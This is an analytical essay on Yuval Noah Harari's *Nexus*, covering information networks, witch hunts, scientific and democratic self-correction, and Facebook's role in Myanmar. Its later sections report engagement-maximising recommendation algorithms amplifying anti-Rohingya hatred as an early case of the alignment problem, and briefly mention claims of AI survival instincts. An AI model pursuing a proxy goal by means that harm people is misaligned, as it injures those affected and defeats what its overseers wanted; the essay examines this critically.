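# Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus: information networks and AI as an agent

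## Information as connection, and the balance of truth and order

*Nexus* is a book by the Israeli historian Yuval Noah Harari. Fern Press in Britain and Random House in the United States published it in September 2024, and a paperback with a new afterword followed in 2025. Harari first worked on medieval and military history and now teaches at the Hebrew University of Jerusalem. He became famous with *Sapiens*, a history of the human species, and his books have sold over 55 million copies, according to Penguin's author page, *Yuval Noah Harari*. *Nexus* is partly a history of how information holds large groups of people together. It is also an argument that artificial intelligence (AI) breaks with that history because it can make decisions by itself.

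The book has three parts. "Human Networks" runs from the first storytellers to modern democracies and dictatorships. "The Inorganic Network" covers what computers change, mostly through events of the 2010s. "Computer Politics" is about how different kinds of state might cope. In the prologue, Harari recalls *Homo Deus* (2016) as a warning that people hoped information technology would bring them health, happiness and power, but it might take power away from them.

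Harari asks why so much information has produced so little wisdom. People today know vastly more than their Stone Age ancestors did, about everything from DNA to distant galaxies, yet they are wrecking their climate and stockpiling doomsday weapons. He thinks the trouble probably lies in how information connects people, since great power always comes from many people cooperating. He therefore disagrees with old stories that blame individual character. In the Greek myth, Phaethon insists on driving the chariot of the sun and scorches the earth. In Goethe's poem "The Sorcerer's Apprentice", a boy enchants a broom to fetch water and cannot make it stop. Harari argues that even kind and sensible people can act terribly together, and points out that most Germans in 1933 were not psychopaths, yet Hitler still came to power.

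### Two views that Harari rejects

Harari uses the term "naive view of information" for the belief that enough information leads to truth, and that truth leads to both power and wisdom. On this view, a health service that gathers data on pathogens finds the real causes of disease, which gives it better medicines and better judgement about when to use them. More information corrects any mistakes and lies along the way. Thousands of doctors with data on millions of patients will do better than one doctor with one patient, and if the doctors conspire to hide something, journalists with access to the data will find it. Even disagreements about values result from missing facts, so a racist is someone who has not yet learned enough biology and history. If this view were right, networks built on delusion should lose in the long run to more honest rivals.

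Most of the people Harari quotes claimed less than this. Ronald Reagan declared in June 1989 that "information is the oxygen of the modern age" and that the microchip would bring down totalitarian control. The Berlin Wall fell five months later, so his forecast was fairly accurate for Eastern Europe, whatever part microchips played. Mark Zuckerberg said Facebook's goal was to help people share more, in order to make the world more open and promote understanding, but he didn't mention wisdom. Google's stated mission is to organize the world's information and make it "universally accessible and useful", which suggests that unsorted information is not much use.

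Other quotations in *Nexus* come closer to the naive view of information. An 1858 editorial in *The New Englander* said the telegraph made it "impossible that old prejudices and hostilities should longer exist". The futurologist Ray Kurzweil credits information technology with a "virtuous circle" that advances health, literacy and democracy, though Harari acknowledges that Kurzweil also analyses the dangers of AI at length. Harari also admits that the naive view is more thoughtful than a few paragraphs can convey. He is describing a general mood, which did exist. Bill Gates, for one, counts himself in an endorsement at the front of the paperback among the people who "saw more information as always a good thing", and concludes that Harari is right.

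Harari also concedes that the naive view of information proved correct in one large case, the fall in child mortality. Goethe was the eldest of seven children, but only he and his sister Cornelia reached the age of seven, and she died at twenty-six. Four of his own five children died within two weeks of birth, probably because the parents' blood groups were incompatible, a condition that killed about half of affected babies in the 1790s and now kills fewer than 2 per cent. Across both generations, three of twelve children reached adulthood, even though the family was well-to-do. Around 1797 perhaps half of all German children lived to fifteen; by 2020 the figure was 99.5 per cent in Germany and 95.6 per cent worldwide. That improvement required collecting and sharing enormous amounts of medical data. Harari objects when holders of the naive view generalise from such cases, because political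 leaders have plenty of information about climate change and nuclear weapons, and it has not made them cooperate.

The "populist view of information" is a shorter chain, from information straight to power. On this view information is a weapon, and judges, doctors, journalists and professors who claim to seek the truth are really after privileges for themselves. Harari finds the view among the followers of Donald Trump, Jair Bolsonaro and the conspiracy movement QAnon, and he traces it back through left-wing thinkers such as Michel Foucault to Karl Marx. (The ancestry is rough. Marx offered his own economics as science, and would hardly have accepted that power is the only reality.)

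Harari calls the populist view incoherent because if every claim is a bid for power, then so is that one, and there is no reason to believe the populist either. He says some populists try to escape this problem by telling people to trust no institution and "do your own research", but no single person can collect temperature records from the whole planet and from past centuries. Others turn to scripture, or to a leader with a mystical bond to the people, and so a movement that began by distrusting everyone's hunger for power gives all power to one ambitious man. Harari's argument works against the extreme view that there is no objective truth, but not against someone who says only that a particular newspaper lied about a particular event, which is an ordinary factual claim and may be true.

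### Information as whatever connects

Harari builds his own account of information partly on the example of a window shutter. During the First World War, a Jewish spy ring in Ottoman Palestine, code-named NILI, passed intelligence to the British. Sarah Aaronsohn, one of its commanders, signalled to ships by opening or closing a shutter in her house by the sea. Ottoman soldiers could see the shutter but learned nothing from it. Later, one of the ring's carrier pigeons landed at the house of an Ottoman officer. He could not decipher the message, but the pigeon itself was enough to show that spies were at work. Any object can therefore be information in the right context, but it is difficult to say which context makes it so.

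Harari defines information as "whatever connects different points into a network". He denies that information as such has to represent anything, whereas on the naive view a thing becomes information when people use it to find out the truth. He keeps the ordinary notion of truth as an accurate representation of reality, though always of certain aspects only. A report that there are ten thousand Ottoman soldiers in Gaza may be correct and still leave out whether they are veterans or raw recruits.

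Harari's first illustration is astrology. Horoscopes have brought couples together and guided Roman emperors, even though they do not describe the future, and Myanmar's junta allegedly moved the country's capital in 2005 on astrological advice. Music is a clearer example, because a marching song keeps soldiers in step, yet it makes no sense to ask whether the tune is true. Harari remarks that music can be bad but not fake. His next example is DNA. A zebra's genes start chemical processes that produce, among other things, adrenaline, which speeds up the heart and sends blood to the legs, so that trillions of cells act together and the zebra runs. The genes do this without containing any picture of a lion. Biologists can ask whether the genes make for a fit animal, but not whether they are true.

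The astrology example does not support Harari's stronger claim that most information does not try to represent anything. Casting the horoscope of a reigning Roman emperor was a capital offence, presumably, as Harari says, because whoever cast it could learn when the emperor would die. Such a law makes sense only if people take horoscopes for descriptions of the future. Some modern readers no doubt enjoy their star signs without believing them, but an emperor who delays a campaign because of the stars is relying on what he thinks is a fact. Astrology therefore connects people through false representation. Harari's account allows for this, since he says elsewhere that erroneous pictures of the world can bind a group as well as accurate ones. Astrology does count against one part of the naive view, the idea that more information corrects error. The US Supreme Court justice Louis Brandeis wrote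 in 1927 that the remedy for false speech is more speech, but the global astrology market was still worth $12.8 billion in 2021, despite all that astronomers had said against astrology.

A more serious worry is that the definition covers nearly everything. If adrenaline is information because it links cells, it is hard to see why a road is not information because it links towns. Defining information as connection also makes Harari's statement that information "always connects" true by definition, since anything that connects nothing would not count as information. He replies in advance that his definition is meant to be useful in history, not in physics or biology, but his heavy reliance on the zebra, a biological example, makes this reply less convincing.

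Harari's historical argument requires only the claim that signs and stories can coordinate people whether or not they are true, which is a much weaker claim than his definition of information as connection. This weaker claim is clear and plausible. It also supports the practical advice he draws from the definition, which is to ask what network a text creates as well as whether it is accurate. His main example is the Bible, which is wrong about human origins and the causes of epidemics but extraordinarily good at joining billions of people.

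### Shared stories, myths and files

Chimpanzee communities usually number 20 to 60 animals, and humans can keep up close ties with no more than a few hundred others, yet the Catholic Church has about 1.4 billion members. Harari's explanation is that a shared story can connect people who don't know each other. A group based on personal acquaintance requires every member to know every other, while a group based on a story requires each member to know only the story. For a thousand people, that means a thousand ties instead of 499,500. Nations, currencies and companies also rest on shared stories. Harari calls them intersubjective, meaning that they exist only because many people believe in them together.

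This is also true of leaders, since almost none of their followers have met them. Stalin once told his son Vasily that neither of them was Stalin. Stalin, he said, was Soviet power, the man in the newspapers and the portraits.

Harari dates the change to about seventy thousand years ago, when he says developments in the brain and in language "apparently" enabled *Homo sapiens* to tell fictional stories and believe them. His evidence is that artistic traditions and trade between bands appeared, and that the species spread quickly out of Africa. This is good evidence that bands had begun to cooperate, but it gives much weaker support to the idea that fiction was the reason. A hostile 2024 review in the New Zealand Listener, *Yuval Noah Harari's Nexus is poorly reasoned, pompous, deliberately provocative blather*, notes that experts attacked *Sapiens* on exactly this point. The reviewer also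 complains that Harari never discusses human language, surely the plainest example of a unifying network. This complaint goes too far, since Harari makes linguistic ability a condition of storytelling here and warns in the prologue that populism undermines language itself.

One anecdote in the book shows how people can come to believe a story that the evidence doesn't support. In October 1918 American artillery was shelling an American battalion by mistake, and a wounded carrier pigeon named Cher Ami supposedly saved the men by delivering their position to headquarters. Harari tells the story in his first chapter and corrects it in his second. Using surviving military records, the historian Frank Blazich found in 2021 that headquarters had learned the position about twenty minutes before any pigeon arrived, and that there is no proof the pigeon was Cher Ami. The legend was good publicity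 for the army's Pigeon Service, and in time even survivors of the battalion came to accept it.

Stories can persuade strangers that they belong together and owe loyalty to the same king, but a kingdom also needs someone to record who owns which field and who has paid his taxes. Bureaucracy does this, and it is Harari's other source of order. By order he means that many people keep cooperating under shared stories and rules. He observes that the *Ramayana*, a Hindu epic set among large agrarian kingdoms, barely covers how they registered property or financed their wars. Myth gives people a reason to obey, and officials use records to determine what each person has to do. Myth and bureaucracy depend on each other, since there would have been no Bible if church officials had not selected, edited and distributed its texts. They also conflict, and Harari suggests that the Catholic and Protestant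 churches split partly over the balance between them.

Critics find all this too neat. The Listener places the book in a genre that the economist Michael Muthukrishna calls "The One Thing That Explains Everything", and Daniel Immerwahr, in an Atlantic review excerpted by The Week, writes of a "taste for provocative simplifications". James Ball, in The Spectator's *Yuval Noah Harari's latest book constructs entire dystopian futures*, applies the thesis to the book itself, arguing that any story, including Harari's, can be told in more than one way. Harari says that he is working from a few chosen examples and not writing a full history of information. That excuses the gaps, but it does not show that information flows mattered more than money or armies in the cases he chose.

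### Why a network needs truth as well as order

An information network needs truth to fight disease, and without order it might not hold together long enough to build a hospital. Kirkus Reviews identifies the balance between truth and order, and the harm done by giving up either, as the theme of the book's treatment of governments. One reason the two conflict is that accurate accounts take effort to produce and are comparatively rare, whereas fictions are easy to make up. Telling the truth is therefore, in Harari's words as quoted by the Listener, "hardly the most efficient way to produce order".

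The second reason is that research may contradict the story that holds people together. According to Genesis, all of humanity descends from one family that lived in the Middle East about four thousand years ago. But archaeologists know that the ancestors of Aboriginal Australians settled their continent more than fifty thousand years ago. A community that bases its laws on Genesis therefore has a motive to silence archaeologists. Still, contradicting the story does not always break up the community. During the COVID-19 pandemic, the pope advised Catholics to isolate themselves and not to gather for prayer. This contradicted much of what the Bible says about plagues, but the Church carried on.

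Building an atomic bomb takes both truth and order, as Harari explains in the Big Think talk *Why advanced societies fall for mass delusion*. The builders have to know that E = mc², and if they ignore the facts the bomb will not explode. But they also need other people to mine the uranium, build the factories, grow the physicists' food and pay for everything. Most of these people will never meet one another or understand the equation. An administration sends the uranium to the right place, and a story about the nation, the revolution or the enemy motivates people to do the work. The story doesn't have to be true, as long as they believe it.

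Harari concludes from this asymmetry that delusion does not necessarily weaken a society. Nazi and Stalinist fantasies about race and class helped make tens of millions of people march in step. The Axis came close to winning in late 1941 and early 1942, and Stalin was the eventual victor. But the bomb also shows how a false story can damage the search for true ones. In 1933 the Nazi race laws cost the physicist Hans Bethe his university post in Tübingen. Ten years later he headed the theoretical division at Los Alamos, working out for the Americans how the bomb would explode.

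## Self-correcting mechanisms in churches, science and states

If large networks run partly on fiction, the people in them need a way to find out when a fiction is doing damage. Harari's answer is the self-correcting mechanism, which he defines in *Why advanced societies fall for mass delusion* as something that lets a person, an animal or an institution identify and correct its own mistakes without relying on the outside world. A child learning to walk gets some help from parents, but mostly falls down, gets up and tries something else. Elections let a country correct its mistakes, because voters who regret their choice can make a different one a few years later.

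Almost every institution corrects some mistakes, even if only by replacing incompetent staff, so the important difference is how strong its self-correcting mechanism is. In Harari's examples, that strength depends on who may point out an error, whether the institution accepts the error as its own, and whether anyone gains by finding it.

Harari's simplest contrast is between the Bible and the US Constitution, which both accepted slavery. The tenth commandment forbids people to covet a neighbour's slave, which implies that the neighbour may own one, and several clauses of the Constitution protected slaveholders. But the Constitution opens with "We the People", and its Article V explains how to amend it. The technical writer Johnson (2025), in *Review of Yuval Noah Harari's "Nexus"*, considers self-correction the book's central idea. On his reading, people can amend a text that admits its human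 origin but not one that claims to come from God, so rabbis had to stretch the fixed text by interpreting it.

Prohibition fits this contrast very well, since Americans banned alcohol by constitutional amendment in 1919 and repealed the ban by another amendment in 1933. Slavery fits much less well. The amendment procedure in Article V had been available for more than seventy years when the Thirteenth Amendment abolished slavery in 1865, and abolition still took a civil war. A procedure for correcting errors is not much use while the people who profit from an error have enough votes to block its correction.

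Churches also correct mistakes, but Harari objects that they blame individual believers and never the institution. According to a saying attributed to Muhammad, God will not let the Muslim community agree on an error. When Pope John Paul II asked forgiveness in 2000 for wrongs in the Catholic past, he spoke of sins committed by the Church's sons and daughters. The reviewer Daniella Zsupan-Jerome finds Harari "antagonistic, hostile" where he writes that the Church "crushed all opposing views". Harari does exaggerate there, since in 1965 the Second Vatican Council went against centuries of preaching by declaring that Christ's death could not be blamed on all Jews. But the bishops did not say that the Church itself had been wrong, so the case still fits Harari's idea of a weak self-correcting mechanism.

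### The witch hunts

Harari's main example of an error that nobody corrected is the European witch hunt. Between 1450 and 1750, courts prosecuted about 90,000 people for witchcraft and executed about half of them. Villagers had believed in harmful magic for centuries, but medieval churchmen mostly restrained prosecutions. Pope Alexander IV issued a canon to limit them in 1258, and church law dismissed witches' night flights as hallucinations. By the fifteenth century, theologians were coming to accept a new theory that witches had made pacts with the devil and belonged to an organised conspiracy against Christian society.

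Heinrich Kramer, a Dominican friar and inquisitor, did more than anyone to spread it. In 1484 a chaplain in Ravensburg asked him to investigate women blamed for strange weather and an outbreak of plague, and two of them were executed. The Church corrected him the following year in Innsbruck, when the local bishop had the accused women released and told him to leave. Kramer responded by writing the *Malleus Maleficarum*, or "Hammer of Witches", first published in about 1487. He included a papal bull against witches and an endorsement from theologians in Cologne. He also named a more famous colleague, Jacob Sprenger, as co-author, which Astral Codex Ten attributes to a wish for better sales.

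The *Malleus* combined the new theory with practical instructions. It urged ordinary magistrates as well as inquisitors to try witches, and it approved of torture, hearsay and indefinite detention, which courts normally did not allow. One of the book's main claims, Religion News Service explains, was that women were morally weak and therefore more likely to become witches.

Print let Kramer get around the bishops who had opposed him. Between 1454 and 1500, European printers produced over 12 million volumes, more than Europe had produced in the previous thousand years. Most books had a single edition, but Kramer's *Malleus* had 28. Copernicus's *On the Revolutions of the Heavenly Spheres* (1543) sold badly by comparison, according to the reading notes in *Information has no essential link to truth* (Wink, 2025). Harari concludes that an unregulated market in information may well reward outrage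 over truth.

Interrogators who had read the manuals then gathered evidence by torturing suspects and asking about the pact with the devil and the witches' gatherings. Suspects in enough pain confessed and named other people who had supposedly been there. Confessions from different towns matched, which looked like independent confirmation, although the questions came from the same few books.

Anyone who noticed the problem had good reason to keep quiet. The *Malleus* begins by arguing that it is heresy to deny that witches exist. When the Jesuit Friedrich Spee argued in 1631 that torture could make anyone confess to witchcraft, he published his book anonymously. Supporting the hunts did not guarantee safety either. In 1589 the authorities in Trier burned a man named Flade, who had earlier been an avid witch-hunter himself, according to ProSocial World's *Witch hunting a lethal cultural virus*.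 On the nearby lands of the abbey of St Maximin, witch-hunters killed about 500 people, a fifth of the population. Meanwhile, rulers appointed specialist witch commissioners, whose careers depended on finding more witches.

### Two statistical studies of the trials

Doten-Snitker, Pfaff and Hsiao (2024), in *Ideational Diffusion and the Great Witch Hunt in Central Europe*, tested whether print spread the hunts. They collected data on 553 cities, about a quarter of which held at least one trial. For each year from 1400 to 1650, they estimated each city's odds of holding its first trial. Their model included the number of editions of the *Malleus* published in the previous ten years, the distance to the places that printed them, recent trials in other cities, and the city's position in the trade network. It also controlled for weather, religious battles and type of city government.

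When the number of recent editions rose from about one to just under three, the odds of a first trial rose by 30 per cent. Trials nearby also raised the odds, as did trade links, especially to well-connected cities. Unusual weather made no difference, which counts against the old theory that people blamed witches for failed harvests.

The evidence about neighbouring cities is stronger than the evidence about books. In any one year, the number of recent editions is the same for every city, so its link with trials might reflect other changes across Central Europe in that decade. Distance from the printers could have helped to separate the influence of books from those changes, but it had no effect. Doten-Snitker and her colleagues reply that books travel easily. They also doubt that printers were simply serving local demand for trials, since only five of the nine cities that printed the *Malleus*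 held any. But the timing is awkward for the argument about books, because half of the editions had appeared by 1520, when trials were still rare, and most prosecutions took place between 1560 and 1630.

The economists Leeson and Russ (2017), in *Witch Trials*, think the Reformation explains this delay. Once Catholics and Protestants competed for the same worshippers, each church could advertise its power over the devil by prosecuting witches. Leeson and Russ gathered records of 43,240 people tried in 21 countries between 1300 and 1850, and used 424 battles between Christian factions to measure how intense the competition was. From 1500 to 1699, each additional battle in a country and decade was associated with about 8 per cent more people tried. The figure fell to 3 per cent when they allowed for lasting differences between countries. Battles in later decades had no clear link with earlier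 trials, as one would expect if competition drove the trials. Weather again made no clear difference.

Battles are only a rough measure of competition for worshippers. Switzerland had four battles and tried almost 9,800 people, while the Netherlands had 54 and tried 369. The data on Central European cities are also mixed, since nearby battles raised the odds of a first trial on one measure and lowered them on another. Still, the theory explains why officials might have wanted to keep making the mistake, which Harari's account does not. It also explains why the trials declined after 1648, when the Peace of Westphalia fixed the religious map of the Holy Roman Empire and left the churches with less to compete for. If so, the hunts faded because churches had less to gain from them, not because somebody exposed the error.

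The witch trials are a problem for Harari's view that independent institutions correct one another's mistakes. Catholics and Protestants were independent and had every reason to expose each other's mistakes, but they copied each other's witch trials. In 1628 Protestants in Wertheim asked their count for more trials, citing the example of Catholic Bamberg and Würzburg. By contrast, Portugal, where the Catholic Church had almost no competition, executed seven witches in all.

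Spain also executed few people for witchcraft, and there the Inquisition did correct itself. The inquisitor Alonso de Salazar Frías reviewed about 1,800 confessions from the Basque country in 1611 and 1612 and found no proof of witchcraft. In 1614 the Inquisition adopted strict rules of evidence that almost ended executions. So a centralised church could correct an error that rival churches were encouraging. Several independent institutions help only if at least one of them gains by saying the others are wrong.

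### How well science corrects itself

Harari credits the Scientific Revolution less to the printing press than to institutions such as the Royal Society of London, founded in 1660, and the French Academy of Sciences, founded in 1666. These institutions and the early journals selected what was worth reading and earned trust by admitting ignorance and looking for mistakes.

Scientific self-correction depends on a state that leaves scientists free to disagree. In 1982 the Israeli scientist Dan Shechtman observed a crystal whose atoms were arranged in an orderly pattern that never repeated, which was impossible according to the textbooks. Linus Pauling, who had won two Nobel prizes, attacked the claim for years, but he couldn't stop other laboratories from checking it, and Shechtman won the Nobel Prize in Chemistry in 2011. In the Soviet Union, by contrast, Stalin backed the agronomist Trofim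 Lysenko, who rejected genetics, and the geneticist Nikolai Vavilov died in prison.

Philosophics' *The Fallibility of Nexus Chapter 4* accepts that self-correction is better than the alternative, but argues that Harari overestimates how fast and how well it works. Large projects that repeated published studies support this criticism. In 2015 the Open Science Collaboration reported repeating 100 psychology studies, and only 36 per cent of the repeats found statistically significant results, compared with 97 per cent of the originals. SCORE, a later project across the social and behavioural sciences, tested claims from 164 papers. About half of the papers replicated, and the effects were typically less than half their original size.

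People may keep believing an error after it has been found. In 2021 the economists Marta Serra-Garcia and Uri Gneezy reported that studies which failed to replicate had attracted more citations than those that replicated. After a failed replication, only 12 per cent of the papers citing the original mentioned the failure.

These results come mostly from psychology and neighbouring fields, so they do not show how reliable physics is. They show that self-correction in science can be slow and incomplete. Harari's comparison with churches still holds, because scientists tested their own colleagues' work and published the failure rates in leading journals, while no church has tested a sample of its doctrines in a similar way.

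### Democracies and totalitarian states

Harari extends the same idea to governments. He defines democracy as "a distributed information network with strong self-correcting mechanisms", in a passage the interviewer reads aloud in The Singju Post's *We Can Split The Atom But Not Distinguish Truth*. Elections are one such mechanism, but a ruler can rig them, or win fairly once and then make it impossible to lose. Harari quotes the Turkish leader Recep Tayyip Erdoğan's remark that democracy is like a tram, which you ride until you reach your destination. A democracy therefore also needs courts, newspapers and universities that the government does not control. It also needs limits on majorities, so that even 99 per cent of voters may not decide to kill the other 1 per cent.

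In a totalitarian state, information flows to one centre. Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* points out that this centre receives more than it can handle and has no mechanism for correcting the serious mistakes that follow. The people who send the information also have reason to lie. Harari compares two nuclear accidents. Independent news organisations reported on the accident at Three Mile Island in Pennsylvania in 1979, and engineers elsewhere learned from it. In 1986 the Soviet authorities kept quiet about the accident at Chernobyl until scientists in Sweden detected the radiation.

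Stalin's collectivisation of agriculture was a far greater disaster. From 1929 the government forced peasants to hand over their land and animals to collective farms, which it expected to produce more. Many peasants slaughtered their animals instead, and harvests fell. Local officials risked punishment for reporting this, and many promised grain that did not exist. As in the witch hunts, officials treated each failure as further proof of a conspiracy. When the grain failed to arrive, the government blamed kulaks, supposedly rich peasants, for hiding it, and sent men to seize whatever they could find. At least five million people died in the famine of 1932 and 1933.

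Stalin admitted to mistakes once, in March 1930, but he blamed them on local officials who had become "dizzy with success", much as a church blames its sinners. When the 1937 census counted millions fewer people than he expected, he suppressed the results and had the organisers arrested.

The economist Amartya Sen gives some independent support to Harari's contrast. He argued that no functioning democracy with a free press has ever had a major famine. India has avoided one since independence, whereas tens of millions of people starved in China after Mao collectivised farming. But Sen also observed that Indian newspapers and voters put up with ordinary malnutrition, which killed large numbers of people every year. Democratic correction seems to work best on disasters that are sudden and easy to see.

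### Whether self-correction helps a network survive

Harari himself raises the hardest objection to strong self-correcting mechanisms, writing that "sacrificing order for truth" has a downside because constant criticism can weaken the shared stories that hold a network together. Scientific journals can encourage criticism partly because they do not have to police the streets or command an army. The Catholic Church has weak self-correcting mechanisms, yet it has outlasted almost every government it has dealt with. In the late 1980s Mikhail Gorbachev allowed Soviet newspapers to discuss the regime's past crimes and present failures, and by the end of 1991 the Soviet Union had dissolved. It had other serious problems, but open criticism probably made it harder to hold together.

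Weak self-correction does not guarantee survival either. The Qin Empire in ancient China, perhaps the most ambitious early attempt at total control, lasted only 15 years. The Catholic Church lost much of northern Europe after it condemned Martin Luther instead of answering his complaints about corruption. The Church is also a misleading example on its own, because many rigid sects have disappeared and few people remember them. Finding out whether self-correcting networks last longer would require comparing many networks, including failed ones, which Harari does not do.

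Harari's argument does not require self-correcting networks to win. He says in the prologue that delusional networks are not doomed to fail, so he cannot also hold that honest ones are bound to succeed. He wants self-correction because an uncorrected error does more damage in a more powerful network. As Johnson quotes him, a "Silicon Age superpower" without good mechanisms "could very well endanger the survival of our species". That is a good reason for people to want such mechanisms, especially if opaque AI decisions make errors harder to find. But a government that fears a reckless rival has less reason to adopt them, because the rival may win before its own mistakes harm it. Harari's cases support the view that self-correcting networks are better to live in, but they don't establish whether such networks are more likely to survive.

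## AI as an agent, and the case of Facebook in Myanmar

Harari argues that AI is an agent and not a tool, because it is the first information technology that can "make decisions and create new ideas by itself". He thinks that with every earlier one, people made the decisions. Printers decided to publish Kramer's *Malleus*, for example, and magistrates decided to act on it. A bomb does not pick its target, and a gramophone can play a symphony but not compose one. In *Artificial Intelligence*, a short essay for the bookseller Barnes & Noble, Harari adds that Gutenberg's press could copy the Bible but could not write a new commentary on it.

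In September 2023 Harari still called AI a tool, telling a London audience that it was "the first tool in history that can make decisions by itself", as Fortune (2023) reported. He now calls it an agent, but the claim about decisions is the same, and it is more modest than the word "agent" may suggest. An agent in this sense need not be conscious. Harari defines intelligence as the ability to attain goals and consciousness as the ability to feel things such as pain or love, and he thinks a computer can have the first without the second. Nor does an agent need a will of its own, since a company can give it a goal and leave it to find the means. Harari sometimes makes stronger claims, which the argument in *Nexus* doesn't depend on. At Davos in January 2026, according to Digital Watch's *An Honest Conversation on AI and Humanity*, he compared AI to a knife that can decide whether to cut salad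 or commit murder, and spoke of survival instincts.

This definition might be too broad. It could include a landmine, for example, which kills people whom nobody selected. Harari's best answer is in an interview with the editor of Noema magazine, *AI Will Take Over Human Systems From Within* (Harari and Gardels), where he says of AIs that "if you can anticipate everything they will do, then it is not AI". Whoever lays a mine knows what will set it off, whereas the people who train a learning system know what goal they gave it but may not know how it will pursue that goal. Harari's main evidence that this unpredictability has already caused a catastrophe comes from Myanmar.

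### Wirathu, the abbot and the news feed

The Rohingya are a mostly Muslim minority in Myanmar, where most people are Buddhist. In August 2017, after attacks by Rohingya militants, the army began a campaign of killing, rape and arson in the western state of Rakhine. Soldiers killed thousands of people and drove more than 700,000, over 80 per cent of the Rohingya in northern Rakhine, into Bangladesh.

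Most people in Myanmar were new to the internet. The price of a SIM card had fallen from nearly $1,000 to just over $1 by early 2014, and by 2016 over 80 per cent of the population had a mobile phone. Schissler (2024) explains in *Beyond Hate Speech and Misinformation* that for many of them Facebook was the whole internet.

Facebook (now Meta) made its money from advertising, so it wanted people to spend more time on the site. Its managers therefore set the goal of increasing "user engagement" for the recommendation algorithms, which choose the posts, videos and groups each user sees. The algorithms tracked what people clicked on, shared and commented on, then showed them more of whatever was likely to get the same response. Posts that made people angry or afraid did very well. According to Harari, the managers chose only the goal, and the algorithms found this way of meeting it themselves: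 "Nobody instructed the AIs to spread hatred and outrage."

Harari illustrates this with two Buddhist clergymen. Wirathu, a monk with a large following, preached against Muslims. The abbot Vithuddha sheltered more than eight hundred Muslims in his monastery and told the mob outside that they would have to kill him too. Harari calls the algorithms "the kingmakers" in the battle for attention between people like these, in a passage reproduced in The Monday Morning Memo's *How Facebook's Algorithms Fueled Anti-Muslim Hate in Myanmar*. The pair is more of a parable than a record of competing posts, since the abbot faced the mob during riots in the town of Meiktila in 2013, when few people in Myanmar had a phone.

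Harari says the algorithms were "more akin to newspaper editors than to printing presses", since an editor decides which stories go on the front page but doesn't write them. Some of Facebook's own staff took a similar view. In March 2020 one of them wrote in an internal memo that "there is no such thing as inaction on Feed", because the software gives every post a score that helps determine who sees it.

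The comparison fails where Harari adds that the algorithms "could have chosen to recommend sermons on compassion or cooking classes". They could have done that only if these had kept people on Facebook longer. An editor can decide that a popular story is too dangerous to print, but the algorithms were built to maximise engagement regardless of danger, and only the managers could change that goal.

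### How much the algorithm did

In 2018 a UN Fact-Finding Mission concluded that social media had played a "significant" role in the atrocities. Its chairman had earlier called that role "determining". But the mission judged Facebook as a place where people posted hatred. One of its members, Chris Sidoti, later told Amnesty International that the mission had no information about how the algorithms worked.

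When Harari says that the algorithms "proactively amplified and promoted" hatred, he is quoting Amnesty International's *The Social Atrocity* (2022), which drew on internal documents leaked by the former Facebook employee Frances Haugen. Meta's staff found that over 70 per cent of the views of one video of Wirathu had come from "chaining", meaning that Facebook played it automatically after another video or suggested it as the next one to watch. Chaining accounted for about half of all the time that people in Myanmar spent on Facebook videos. However, these figures are from 2020, three years after the massacres. The much-quoted figure that 64 per cent of all joins to extremist groups came from recommendations is from a 2016 presentation about German political groups.

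Some evidence comes from Myanmar before 2017. In July 2014 a false rumour on Facebook that Muslims had raped a Buddhist girl set off deadly riots in Mandalay. Local activists then promoted "flower speech" stickers for people to post under hateful messages in protest, but they noticed that Facebook's software counted the stickers as engagement and showed the messages to more people. This is a good example of Harari's mechanism, because nobody at Facebook wanted it to happen. However, the activists only observed the effect and did not measure it. Amnesty asked Meta what it had done before 2017 to stop its algorithms from amplifying hatred, and Meta declined to answer because of pending lawsuits. Nobody outside the company knows what share of the hateful content people saw in 2016 and 2017 came from recommendations.

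Much of the anti-Rohingya hate speech on Facebook came from the army. The Independent Investigative Mechanism for Myanmar's *Anti-Rohingya Hate Speech on Facebook* (2024) traced 43 Facebook pages to a single network with clear ties to the military. The pages often shared administrators and internet addresses, and sometimes posted the same material within minutes of each other. Most had no visible link to the army, and some were about celebrities and popular culture. The Irrawaddy reported that UN investigators found 10,485 items of hate speech on the pages from July to December 2017. People who followed such a page for celebrity news had chosen to see its posts, so the army could reach them even without a recommendation from Facebook's algorithm. The army also paid Facebook to promote some of its posts.

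Other publishers spread hatred to make money. In 2016 Facebook introduced Instant Articles in Myanmar, a programme that paid publishers according to how many people viewed and clicked on their articles. In 2015 six of the ten websites with the most engagement on Facebook in Myanmar belonged to legitimate news organisations. By 2017 only two did, and by 2018 none. Some of the new sites, whose owners could earn ten times the average salary, claimed that Muslims were hiding weapons in mosques. The algorithm helped determine which articles earned the most, but managers had decided to pay for engagement.

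Managers also knew about the danger. Activists warned Facebook repeatedly between 2012 and 2017, and some travelled to its headquarters in California to say it might contribute to a genocide. In mid-2014 the company had one Burmese-speaking moderator for all of Myanmar. Harari says the algorithms "did something unexpected and unanticipated", which may be true of the first years, but by 2017 the managers had no excuse to be surprised.

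Soldiers did the killing, and the army had driven Rohingya into Bangladesh long before Facebook existed, roughly 200,000 in 1978 and about 250,000 in 1991 and 1992. Kissane's *Meta in Myanmar, Part II* describes how, in the years before 2017, calls to destroy the Rohingya also spread through temples, officers' speeches and anonymous Bluetooth messages in cafés. A different algorithm therefore probably would not have stopped the army, but it might well have reduced public support for the campaign or the number of civilians who joined in.

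Schissler, who worked in Myanmar in the years before the massacres, notes that many people now treat Facebook's causal role as an established fact and use Myanmar as a template for thinking about other technologies, including AI. He thinks Facebook did harm, but objects that nearly everyone has looked only at posts about the Rohingya. Genocide also requires people who will support it or at least keep quiet, and Schissler argues that Facebook helped produce them through "in-group policing", in which members of a group punish one another for stepping out of line. In one case Amnesty describes, a post called a human rights defender a "national traitor" for allegedly cooperating with the UN mission. People shared it over 1,000 times, and some commenters called for his death. If Schissler is right, someone like the abbot had to fear his fellow Buddhists as well as compete with Wirathu for attention,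 and Harari's contrast between hateful and compassionate sermons leaves out that fear.

The courts have not settled how much of this was Meta's fault. Rohingya refugees sued the company for $150 billion in late 2021, according to The Jakarta Post's *Myanmar army behind Facebook pages spewing hate speech* (2024). By mid-2024 there were cases in the United States, Britain and Ireland, but no court had found Meta liable. Refugee groups had also asked Meta to fund a $1 million education project in the camps, but it refused.

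### From engagement to the alignment problem

Harari treats Myanmar as an early case of the alignment problem, the difficulty of making an AI system's goals and its choice of means match what people want. He starts with the Prussian general Carl von Clausewitz's argument that a war makes sense only if it serves a political goal. Napoleon won spectacular battles that did France little lasting good, and the Americans defeated Iraq's army in 2003 without getting the Middle East they had hoped for. In a passage quoted in *The Alignment Problem* (2026), Harari writes that both Napoleon and George W. Bush "fell victim to the alignment problem". Engagement, like military victory, is easy to measure, and people who try to maximise it can lose sight of what it was for.

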